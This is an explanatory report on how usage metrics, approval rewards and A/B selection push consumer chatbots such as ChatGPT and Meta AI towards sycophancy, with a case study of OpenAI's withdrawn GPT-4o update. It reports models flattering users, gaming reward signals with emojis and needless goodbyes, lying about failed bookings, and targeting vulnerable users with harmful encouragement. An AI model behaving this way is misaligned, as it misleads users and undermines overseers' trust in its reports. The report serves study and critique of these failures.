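# Commercial pressures on the safety tuning of consumer chatbots

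## What is safety tuning, and who decides how a consumer chatbot behaves?

Safety tuning is the training, written instructions, filters and age rules that a company uses to limit harmful behaviour by a chatbot. A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers directly to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok or Meta AI. Some firms also sell companion chatbots, which they design or market as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In each case, the company decides how warm, frank and cautious the product is. It also needs people to use the product, pay for it and think well of it, and critics suspect that these needs distort the safety tuning.

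OpenAI has described its procedure in some detail. Other companies use broadly similar techniques but are free to combine and weight them differently.

### The layers that set behaviour

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can continue a passage, but it has no settled manner or limits. The company adds those in post-training, which OpenAI described as two steps in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the company trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process rates them and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

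The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores used in training to favour some replies over others. OpenAI uses several at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The company picks the signals and decides how heavily each one counts, and those choices shape much of a chatbot's character. Signals can be used to restrain a chatbot as well as to make it popular. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the company graded replies for flattery and used the grades in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its published report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to help fully with risky requests or to refuse them, but it trained GPT-5 to give as much help as the safety policy allows. That might mean explaining a biological process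 in general terms without the laboratory detail.

A company can also shape a trained model's behavior with a system prompt, a block of instructions that it places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Changing the prompt is quick because it requires no retraining. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational this way in January 2026. But OpenAI found that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does.

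Filters are separate programs that screen what goes into or comes out of the model. Because of them, the product can behave differently from the model a company tested. OpenAI runs its content tests on the model without these outer safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). One of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched its predecessor in every category of forbidden content except gore and sexual material. For sexual material, OpenAI pointed to an extra safeguard outside the model that is meant to stop graphic erotic text from reaching users.

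Since January 2026 OpenAI has also estimated its users' ages. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its prediction model uses the age of the account, the hours when someone is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If the estimate is below 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, sexual or romantic role play and content promoting extreme dieting. OpenAI applies the stricter settings when it is unsure. Since August 2026 it has placed such accounts in a separate teen version, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). An adult whom the system misjudges can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification firm. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the company shows no advertisements to accounts it predicts to be under 18. A wrong estimate therefore either exposes a child to adult material or restricts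 what an adult can do and stops OpenAI from showing that adult advertisements.

### Written rules and their authors

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. The company has revised it repeatedly, most recently in August 2026. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sorts instructions into five levels of authority:

- Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
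- System rules, which only OpenAI can set and which it can vary by product or by the user's age.
- Developer instructions, from businesses that build on OpenAI's models.
- User instructions.
- Guidelines, which give way to mere context. A request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

So users have a good deal of say over tone and format, while the company keeps control of the limits.

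Two passages deal directly with commerce. OpenAI lists three goals for its models, one of which is to keep OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A root rule forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI. In the rule's worked example, a user who is short of money asks about the paid plan, and the approved reply says the free plan may well be enough.

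That rule covers the model's aims in a conversation. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a further commitment about OpenAI's own aims in training the model, which is to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment depends heavily on the word "non-beneficial", since OpenAI judges which time is beneficial.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec. Staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications comment on proposals, and a broad group from these teams approves the final text. The people responsible for growth and the company's public image therefore take part in the same process as those responsible for safety. This is normal in a company, and it doesn't show that any particular rule came from a commercial motive.

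Models also don't always follow the written rules. OpenAI aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of how its models actually behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short, everyday prompts that covered every policy section and were not designed to trick the model. It found compliance of 72% for the older GPT-4o and 89% for the best model, GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe work at OpenAI, used one of its models to grade the responses, and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

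### How a new version reaches the public

Launch review covers the checks on a new model version and the final decision on whether to release it to the public. In May 2025, OpenAI described four kinds of check in its launch review, after it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, for flattering users too much.

OpenAI tested a candidate version with offline evaluations, in which staff run the model on fixed sets of prompts and score the answers. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI used the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model.

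Experienced staff also spent long periods talking to the candidate model, in spot checks that OpenAI called "vibe checks". They openly relied on judgement and taste to catch problems that automated tests miss.

Safety evaluations tested whether the model met a minimum standard. They mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. For its most powerful models, OpenAI also tested whether they could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and it used red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures.

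If a candidate still looked promising, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, an experiment that gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. People weighed offline scores, spot checks and A/B tests when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confident invention of false facts), but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. It had no pre-launch test for flattery. A version that did harm by pleasing people could therefore pass every check that could formally block its launch, as the GPT-4o update did.

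OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. By November 2025 it had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch tests. But a bad test result does not necessarily block a launch. In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test that used simulated, adversarial users. OpenAI released it anyway because experiments with real users had shown no rise in bad replies, and promised to investigate why the results differed.

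There is a reasonable case for that decision. OpenAI has explained that offline tests come closer to a worst case, while online measurements show how common a problem is in actual use. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of traffic, so an online test would need to be large to detect a modest change in them.

A month later, OpenAI did stop a launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond what users had asked for. Behavioural findings can evidently now block a release. But deception and overreach are different faults from flattery, so this decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model whose flattery users liked.

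### Two opposite failures, and the numbers companies watch

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. Praising a poor business plan is a mild example, and OpenAI also counted validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy. Over-refusal is declining or hedging on harmless requests. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company and receives ethical questions to consider first. Correcting sycophancy usually means tightening a model's limits, while correcting over-refusal usually means loosening them, so looser limits are not necessarily worse.

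An engagement metric measures how much people use a product. Daily active users are the number of different people who use it on a given day, and companies count weekly and monthly users the same way. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. If 1,000 people try a chatbot on Monday and 400 of them use it the following Monday, its seven-day retention is 40%. Time spent is how long people use the product. Ratings such as thumbs-up are slightly different because they record approval of one reply, not the amount of use.

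*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that OpenAI does not measure success by time spent or clicks. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to what is useful. That is often true, but people also come back to what they depend on, and retention figures don't distinguish between the two.

### Three commercial pressures

Usage, revenue and reputation are separate pressures, and each can push towards looser or tighter limits.

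Companies that want people to use their chatbots more have a reason to make replies agreeable and less guarded. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and the like, crediting user feedback. But people also abandon products that irritate or frighten them. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut back on teaser phrases like "You'll never believe…", which a company seeking only longer conversations might have kept.

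Revenue comes from subscribers, advertisers and business customers, who want different things. Paying adults may resent restrictions, and OpenAI expects developers who impose "overly restrictive rules" on their users to be less competitive. But an advertiser may not want its name beside an erotic role play, and a bank doesn't want a model that insults its customers.

Reputation, which here includes legal exposure, can push a company to make its chatbot more cautious or more permissive. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, noted that OpenAI was hit with seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025, and such suits encourage caution. But a chatbot can also get a bad reputation for preaching or censorship. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI presented the revised spec as a commitment to let people explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions".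 OpenAI offered age prediction both as protection for teenagers and as a way to "treat adults like adults".

Therefore, nobody can infer a company's motive just from whether it loosens or tightens a chatbot's limits. A company may loosen a limit to correct a real fault or tighten one to please advertisers.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

A claim that commercial pressure altered a chatbot covers what the company did, why it did it, and how that affected users. Evidence that is strong on one of these points is often weak on another.

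Companies rarely invent faults against their own interest, so there was little reason to doubt OpenAI when it conceded that it had launched the GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. Such admissions are less reliable about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and a company chooses how much to disclose. Favourable statements from the same company, such as its statement about not counting time spent, deserve less weight still, though they are good evidence of what it has promised.

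Internal documents (emails, policy drafts, test results) give the closest view of a company's motives because they were written for colleagues rather than the public. But leakers and lawyers decide which pages become public, and one manager's email may not reflect what the company finally did.

Anonymous staff can describe meetings that no document records. Readers cannot check who is speaking or whether that person has a grievance, so they depend on the news outlet's checks. An account is more reliable if several independent sources agree on it, and much more so if the company confirms it.

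An allegation in a lawsuit is one side's case, written to win. Until a court tests it, it establishes little more than that someone made the claim. For instance, OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager and maintained that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Diplo's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. If a complaint quotes an internal email, the quotation is documentary evidence, though incomplete, but the complaint's surrounding account is still an allegation.

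Experiments provide the best evidence of how a chatbot affects its users. When researchers randomly assign people to different versions, they can attribute any difference between the groups beyond chance to the version. A company's own A/B tests involve real users in ordinary life, but the company decides what to measure and publish. Outside researchers usually publish their methods, but they often have to use short sessions, paid volunteers or invented prompts. Either kind of experiment may show that flattery brings people back, but not that any company flattered them for that reason.

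## How can a usage metric change what a chatbot says?

A usage metric affects a chatbot's replies only if something in the company connects the two, which can happen in three main ways. The company can train the chatbot with user approval as a reward signal, it can release whichever version keeps the most users, or its managers can write rules and prompts to meet a usage target. The first two can make a chatbot more flattering without anyone at the company intending it.

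### Training on approval

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. In training, the company scores each possible reply on a main signal, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, and on a second signal that predicts whether users would give a thumbs-up. A candid reply scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.50 on thumbs-up, because some people dislike criticism. A flattering reply scores 0.60 and 0.90. The company adds the two scores, multiplying the second by a weight, w:

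total = main + w × thumbs-up

The candid reply therefore scores 0.80 + 0.50w and the flattering reply 0.60 + 0.90w, where w is the weight on thumbs-up. The flattering reply scores 0.20 lower on the main signal but 0.40 higher on thumbs-up, so it wins when w exceeds 0.5. At a weight of 0.4, the candid reply wins by 1.00 to 0.96. At 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 1.14 to 1.10, and training makes similar replies more likely.

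A company can cross that threshold without changing w. If some other change halves the candid reply's lead on the main signal, to 0.10, a weight just above 0.25 is enough. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the flattering GPT-4o update, saying that a new thumbs-up signal helped weaken the main one.

Real training shifts probabilities and does not simply pick a winner. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), looking at cases where a model agrees with a user's false belief. They started from the replies that a model would give before this training. If the agreeing replies tend to earn more reward than the correcting ones, training increases sycophancy. When the training is light, the change is roughly

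change in sycophancy ≈ β × covariance of agreement and reward

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. If the covariance is negative, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. So user feedback isn't harmful in itself, and a thumbs-down on a wrong answer can teach accuracy. The effect also nearly disappears if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with, since training then has few such replies to reinforce. But Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common, and that behaviour drifted in all the configurations they tried.

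*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of this kind of training on real users. Meta based a reward on the heart-shaped "love" reaction that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI, partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. It trained a model to predict the reaction and used the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, which gave the love reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested each version on at least a million prompts.

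Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, but they remained rare. The 28% rise took the rate from about 0.10% of replies to 0.128%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher, and the safety score dropped at both. The love reward tended to give proper refusals lower scores, because users seldom react to a refusal with Love.

Rewarding the model for hearts from users made its tone more cheerful. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% when the reward had the higher weight, and the model sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Here it probably discouraged longer use, so training on approval doesn't always produce a chatbot that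 keeps people talking longer. Han and colleagues measured tone, not sycophancy, and their results are good evidence only that an approval reward changes a model's manner and can make it somewhat less helpful.

### Experiments with simulated users

About six months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested how bad the results of such training could get. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training. Over several rounds, they trained it on approval or disapproval from other language models playing the users.

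Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, the model claimed the booking had succeeded. It also agreed with extreme political opinions and left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users were gullible or over-dependent and approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from details of their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% sound advice. An average across all users would barely reflect this harm.

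The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding conventional safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training.

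Meta's later test on real users produced much milder faults, namely more cheerful replies and needless goodbyes. This is only partly reassuring, because Meta also trained for safety and helpfulness. Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation and found that love reactions rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship. But they counted reactions, not harm, so their comparison could miss harm to a small minority of users.

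In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, election statements or social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people choosing between the two messages in each pair, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In one version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content.

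The table gives El and Zou's results for text feedback. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the win rate exceeds 50%, the rate an untrained model would have against itself.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Fault measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
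| Elections | Qwen | +3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The faults usually increased, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. But disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell, so winning over an audience did not always involve more falsehood. The paper's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation sounds more alarming than the absolute rise, which was from 1.66% to 4.79%. Another headline pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

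Researchers can use simulated users to run training that would be unethical to try on vulnerable people. Such experiments can show that training will teach a chatbot to find and exploit a weakness if users have it, but not how many real users have it or how large the effect would be in a real product. Williams and colleagues wrote the weakness into their simulated users. They argued that a small minority of users could plausibly have it, and their 2% result assumed no more than that.

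There is also direct evidence that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing users. The models gave uniformly positive feedback, while the people expressed dissatisfaction where it was due. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a growing body of research finding that simulated users are too predictable and cooperative. El and Zou did check one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in appeal was therefore real, but the check did not establish that the false claims caused it.

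### Choosing the version that keeps users

A company can end up with a more flattering chatbot even if it keeps usage metrics out of training. Suppose it builds ten candidate versions, tries each on a random group of users and releases the one with the best retention. If the more flattering candidates tend to retain more users, the company will tend to release a flattering one.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if retention and flattery both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) across the candidates. Measure each in standard deviations from the candidates' average, and call the correlation between them r. A candidate's flattery is then r times its retention, plus an unrelated part that averages zero. The winner has the highest retention of the n candidates, so

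expected flattery of the winner = r × expected maximum of n standard normal values

If a company picks the candidate with the highest usage score out of ten, the winner's expected score is about 1.54 standard deviations above average. If the correlation r between usage and flattery is 0.5, the winner's expected flattery is about 0.77 standard deviations above average, which is more than that of roughly 78% of candidates. The figure is 0.28 with two candidates and 1.25 with a hundred. If the company builds each new set of ten candidates from the last winner, and they vary around it in the same way, expected flattery would rise by about three standard deviations over four releases.

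The 0.5 is an illustration. If flattery drives users away, r is negative and the same procedure makes the chatbot more candid. Errors in measuring retention also shrink the effect, because the company sometimes picks a version whose measured retention was high by chance.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests by Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers left the chatbot's own model, GPT-J 6B, unchanged during the tests. For each message, the model drafted four replies, and a smaller scoring model chose which one to send. The researchers had trained the scoring models on past conversations to predict whether the user would continue, whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, or both. They then followed separate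 groups of new users for 30 days, with at least 10,000 users planned for each group, and compared them with users whose chatbot had no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had stayed for 30 days without a scoring model, a 30.3% increase would mean that 13% stayed with one. The scoring model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so the choice of metric matters. In a separate test, choosing among eight drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, as one would expect with more drafts to choose from.

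The tests are strong evidence that a company can select replies for engagement and keep more users as a result. But Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement, so their results don't show whether the winning replies were more flattering or just better written. Chai continued to compare models this way. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from the company, conceded that retention may not match what is really of interest, but the measure it added was the average time spent per visiting user.

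The models in those tests are now very old. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger programme at Meta, for the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The programme combined selection with training. The team trained the models mainly on the judgements of paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were, and then compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of the eight versions released raised engagement, and one increased use per active user by 18.2%. The team also changed its method of reinforcement learning because the new one did better in A/B tests.

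Across 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. In samples of real user traffic, false refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Some of this change improved the product, since the earlier versions had refused many harmless requests. The rise in positive tone is harder to interpret because it could reflect courtesy or flattery, and the main response metrics that Nie and colleagues list do not include sycophancy.

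Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues therefore kept the thumbs-up signal out of reinforcement learning, though they still used it to help rank replies for other training data.

Usage tests can also expose a fault. The team's reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but in an A/B test, people used version 12 slightly less. It had learned to get high scores from the reward model, partly by using a lot of emojis.

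### Why a safety threshold does not stop selection

Meta released only versions that had passed automated safety checks and red teaming. A company with such a rule still has to choose among the versions that pass, and it can choose based on user retention.

Suppose a company starts with 20 candidate models and rejects ten because they would help a criminal. If that fault is unrelated to flattery, the remaining ten vary in flattery just as the original 20 did. If the correlation between retention and flattery (r) is 0.5, the one with the best retention is still expected to be 0.77 standard deviations more flattering than average. The safety test works, but it doesn't test for flattery, and the same was true of OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update.

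A threshold for flattery itself would help, but only partly. If the company rejects any version that flatters users unduly in more than 5% of test conversations, versions with rates of 1%, 3% and 4.9% all pass. If flattery also improves retention, the company will tend to release the version at 4.9%. The test may also miss flattery that occurs only in conversations unlike those it includes, as with the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues found.

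To remove the pressure, a company would have to choose among the passing versions by something other than usage, or subtract a penalty for flattery from each version's retention score. The penalty would need a weight, and setting it too low would recreate the problem of w.

Some companies may also add a popularity threshold. Han and colleagues found that their model's predictions on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in love reactions across ten versions of Meta's chatbot. They suggested using the predictions, alongside checks on safety, helpfulness and accuracy, to block versions predicted to get fewer love reactions. Under such a rule, a safe and more candid version could be blocked because people liked it less.

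### Rules and prompts written to meet a target

Managers can also change a chatbot's behaviour directly. Suppose a company asks a product team to raise seven-day retention from 40% to 42%. The team looks at where people stop using the chatbot and finds that many leave after a warning or a refusal. Someone rewrites the system prompt to shorten warnings and end replies with a question. The team runs an A/B test and keeps the new prompt if retention rises.

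A company can change what a chatbot says very quickly by rewriting its system prompt. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, while the full return to the older model began on Monday and took about 24 hours. A company could loosen a chatbot's limits just as fast. xAI's prompts for Grok's companion characters are instructions of this general type, whatever the motive.

A manager's decision can also affect training through the guidelines that people write for annotators. A disappointing usage figure for version 12 led Nie and colleagues to change their annotation guidelines and training data, and later versions were more restrained, with fewer emojis.

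Written rules often leave better evidence of motive than training or selection does. A prompt has an author and a date, and an email may explain why someone changed it. The only record of a reward signal may be a weight in a configuration file, and the only recorded reason for a launch may be good A/B results. An outsider who sees a flattering reply can't tell whether a written rule, training or selection produced it.

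### Rewarding longer-term well-being

If immediate approval is a poor guide to what helps people, companies could reward chatbots for how users fare later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that every provider should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They gave the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romantic partner's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can stop the person from facing the situation, even though each reply would score well on its own.

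Anderson and colleagues described three ways a company could measure whether a chatbot helps its users. The cheapest is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view, though researchers would still have to show that these features lead to better outcomes. A costlier option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The most expensive is to follow users over time and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

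A user may regret a decision three months and forty conversations later, and the company then faces the credit-assignment problem of working out which replies, if any, contributed. Work, health, friends and family will also have affected the outcome. Even retention, which a company can observe without asking anyone, is hard to predict from single replies, as Han and colleagues noted.

Sample size is a smaller obstacle for the largest companies. Suppose 10% of users regret following a chatbot's advice and a better version would reduce that to 9%. A conventional test would need about 13,500 survey responses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in 20 responds, the company must contact about 270,000 people per version. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that, though a small companion app might not.

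The more serious problem is that users' answers can be misleading. People who have stopped using the chatbot, or whom it has harmed, may be less likely to reply, and a user whom it has flattered into a bad decision may report being content. If a company then trains a model on those reports, it gives the model another signal it can learn to exploit.

Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up data are noisy and raise privacy concerns, and they want companies to collect as little as possible, and only with consent. They also take seriously the objection that a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life. To address this, they would let users choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and let users overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. The users who most need candour may also not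 choose a mode that offers it.

A better reward in training would not be enough either if the company still chose releases by retention. It could train ten versions for well-being, release the one that kept the most users, and still get the extra flattery calculated earlier. Anderson and colleagues want companies to repeat their well-being tests after every major update, but companies would also have to use the results when deciding what to release.

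Shapira and colleagues proposed a narrower remedy that needs no follow-up. They would calculate a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy, and subtract it from the reward. Their definition of sycophancy depends on knowing that the user's belief is false, which is usually possible when someone has made an arithmetic mistake but much harder when someone asks whether to leave a marriage.

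## What happened when ChatGPT's usage data and its testers disagreed?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well with users in an A/B test, although some of the company's testers had doubts. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations within about a week of the launch. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

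### How OpenAI came to watch return rates

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money, and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. He told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track ChatGPT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Some colleagues were unhappy. They were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and they asked why it mattered whether anyone used the product. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Turley gave this account on the record, about his own work, so there is little reason to doubt it.

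OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. In Journal reporting reproduced by Low (2025), a person who had worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as "like a 'wow' bump". A later Journal article, republished by To Vima, reported that people inside OpenAI partly credited GPT-4o for big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

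These claims about growth come from unnamed people who spoke to a single newspaper. OpenAI also changed many other things about ChatGPT in those two years, so a jump on an internal dashboard is weaker evidence than an A/B test. Still, the reports suggest that staff believed training on user preferences brought people back, even if they may have misjudged the size of the effect.

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At that time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company had no count of users in trouble comparable to the hourly counts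 it could make of all users.

### The launch of HH

For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each using a slightly different method to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety with some of its users. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Choosing by usage among versions that have already done well on safety tests can favour flattery even if nobody wants it, as the earlier calculation showed.

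OpenAI then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway and finished rolling it out on 25 April.

Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and it began the rollback on Monday 28 April.

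### Where the company and the newspaper agree

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two explanations, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to "short-term feedback". The longer postmortem of 2 May described the decision to release the update. Test results and A/B results were good, but they conflicted with "the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI went with the users who had tried the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

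The employees who spoke to the Times described the same decision as the company did, and both said OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's views or manner, but it had not made their work part of launch review. These points are about as certain as they can be without the internal records, because the company admitted them against its own interest and several employees gave matching accounts.

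Only the Times reported that HH had raised the rate at which people came back. OpenAI wrote that users "liked" the version, and mentioned "usage patterns" in a general list of what its A/B tests measure. OpenAI's omission of the return rate matters because managers who relied on good ratings may simply have misjudged quality, whereas relying on return rates would mean they were following a measure of growth. But HH did well on both, so the reporting doesn't establish which one persuaded the people who approved it.

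The two accounts differ most on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The three employees who spoke to the Times described a Slack channel devoted to sycophancy. The accounts could both be true, since OpenAI was writing about its formal testing and conceded that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not report who read the channel. If the people who approved the launch had seen it, OpenAI left out something important when it described testers as feeling that the model was "slightly off".

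OpenAI thought that changes to feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked good alone, might together have done the damage. According to the Times, staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, includes two more explanations. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback. These explanations are compatible, but outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

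Georgetown Law also noted that OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that month. The cuts may have mattered, but they do not explain the launch well, because the testers still noticed that something was wrong. Georgetown Law's brief included the question of who had authorised the release, and the Times did not name that person.

### The version that replaced it

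OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an earlier version from late March that was also too flattering. Altman admitted on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. In its public explanations, OpenAI described GG only as "more balanced". According to the Times, the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

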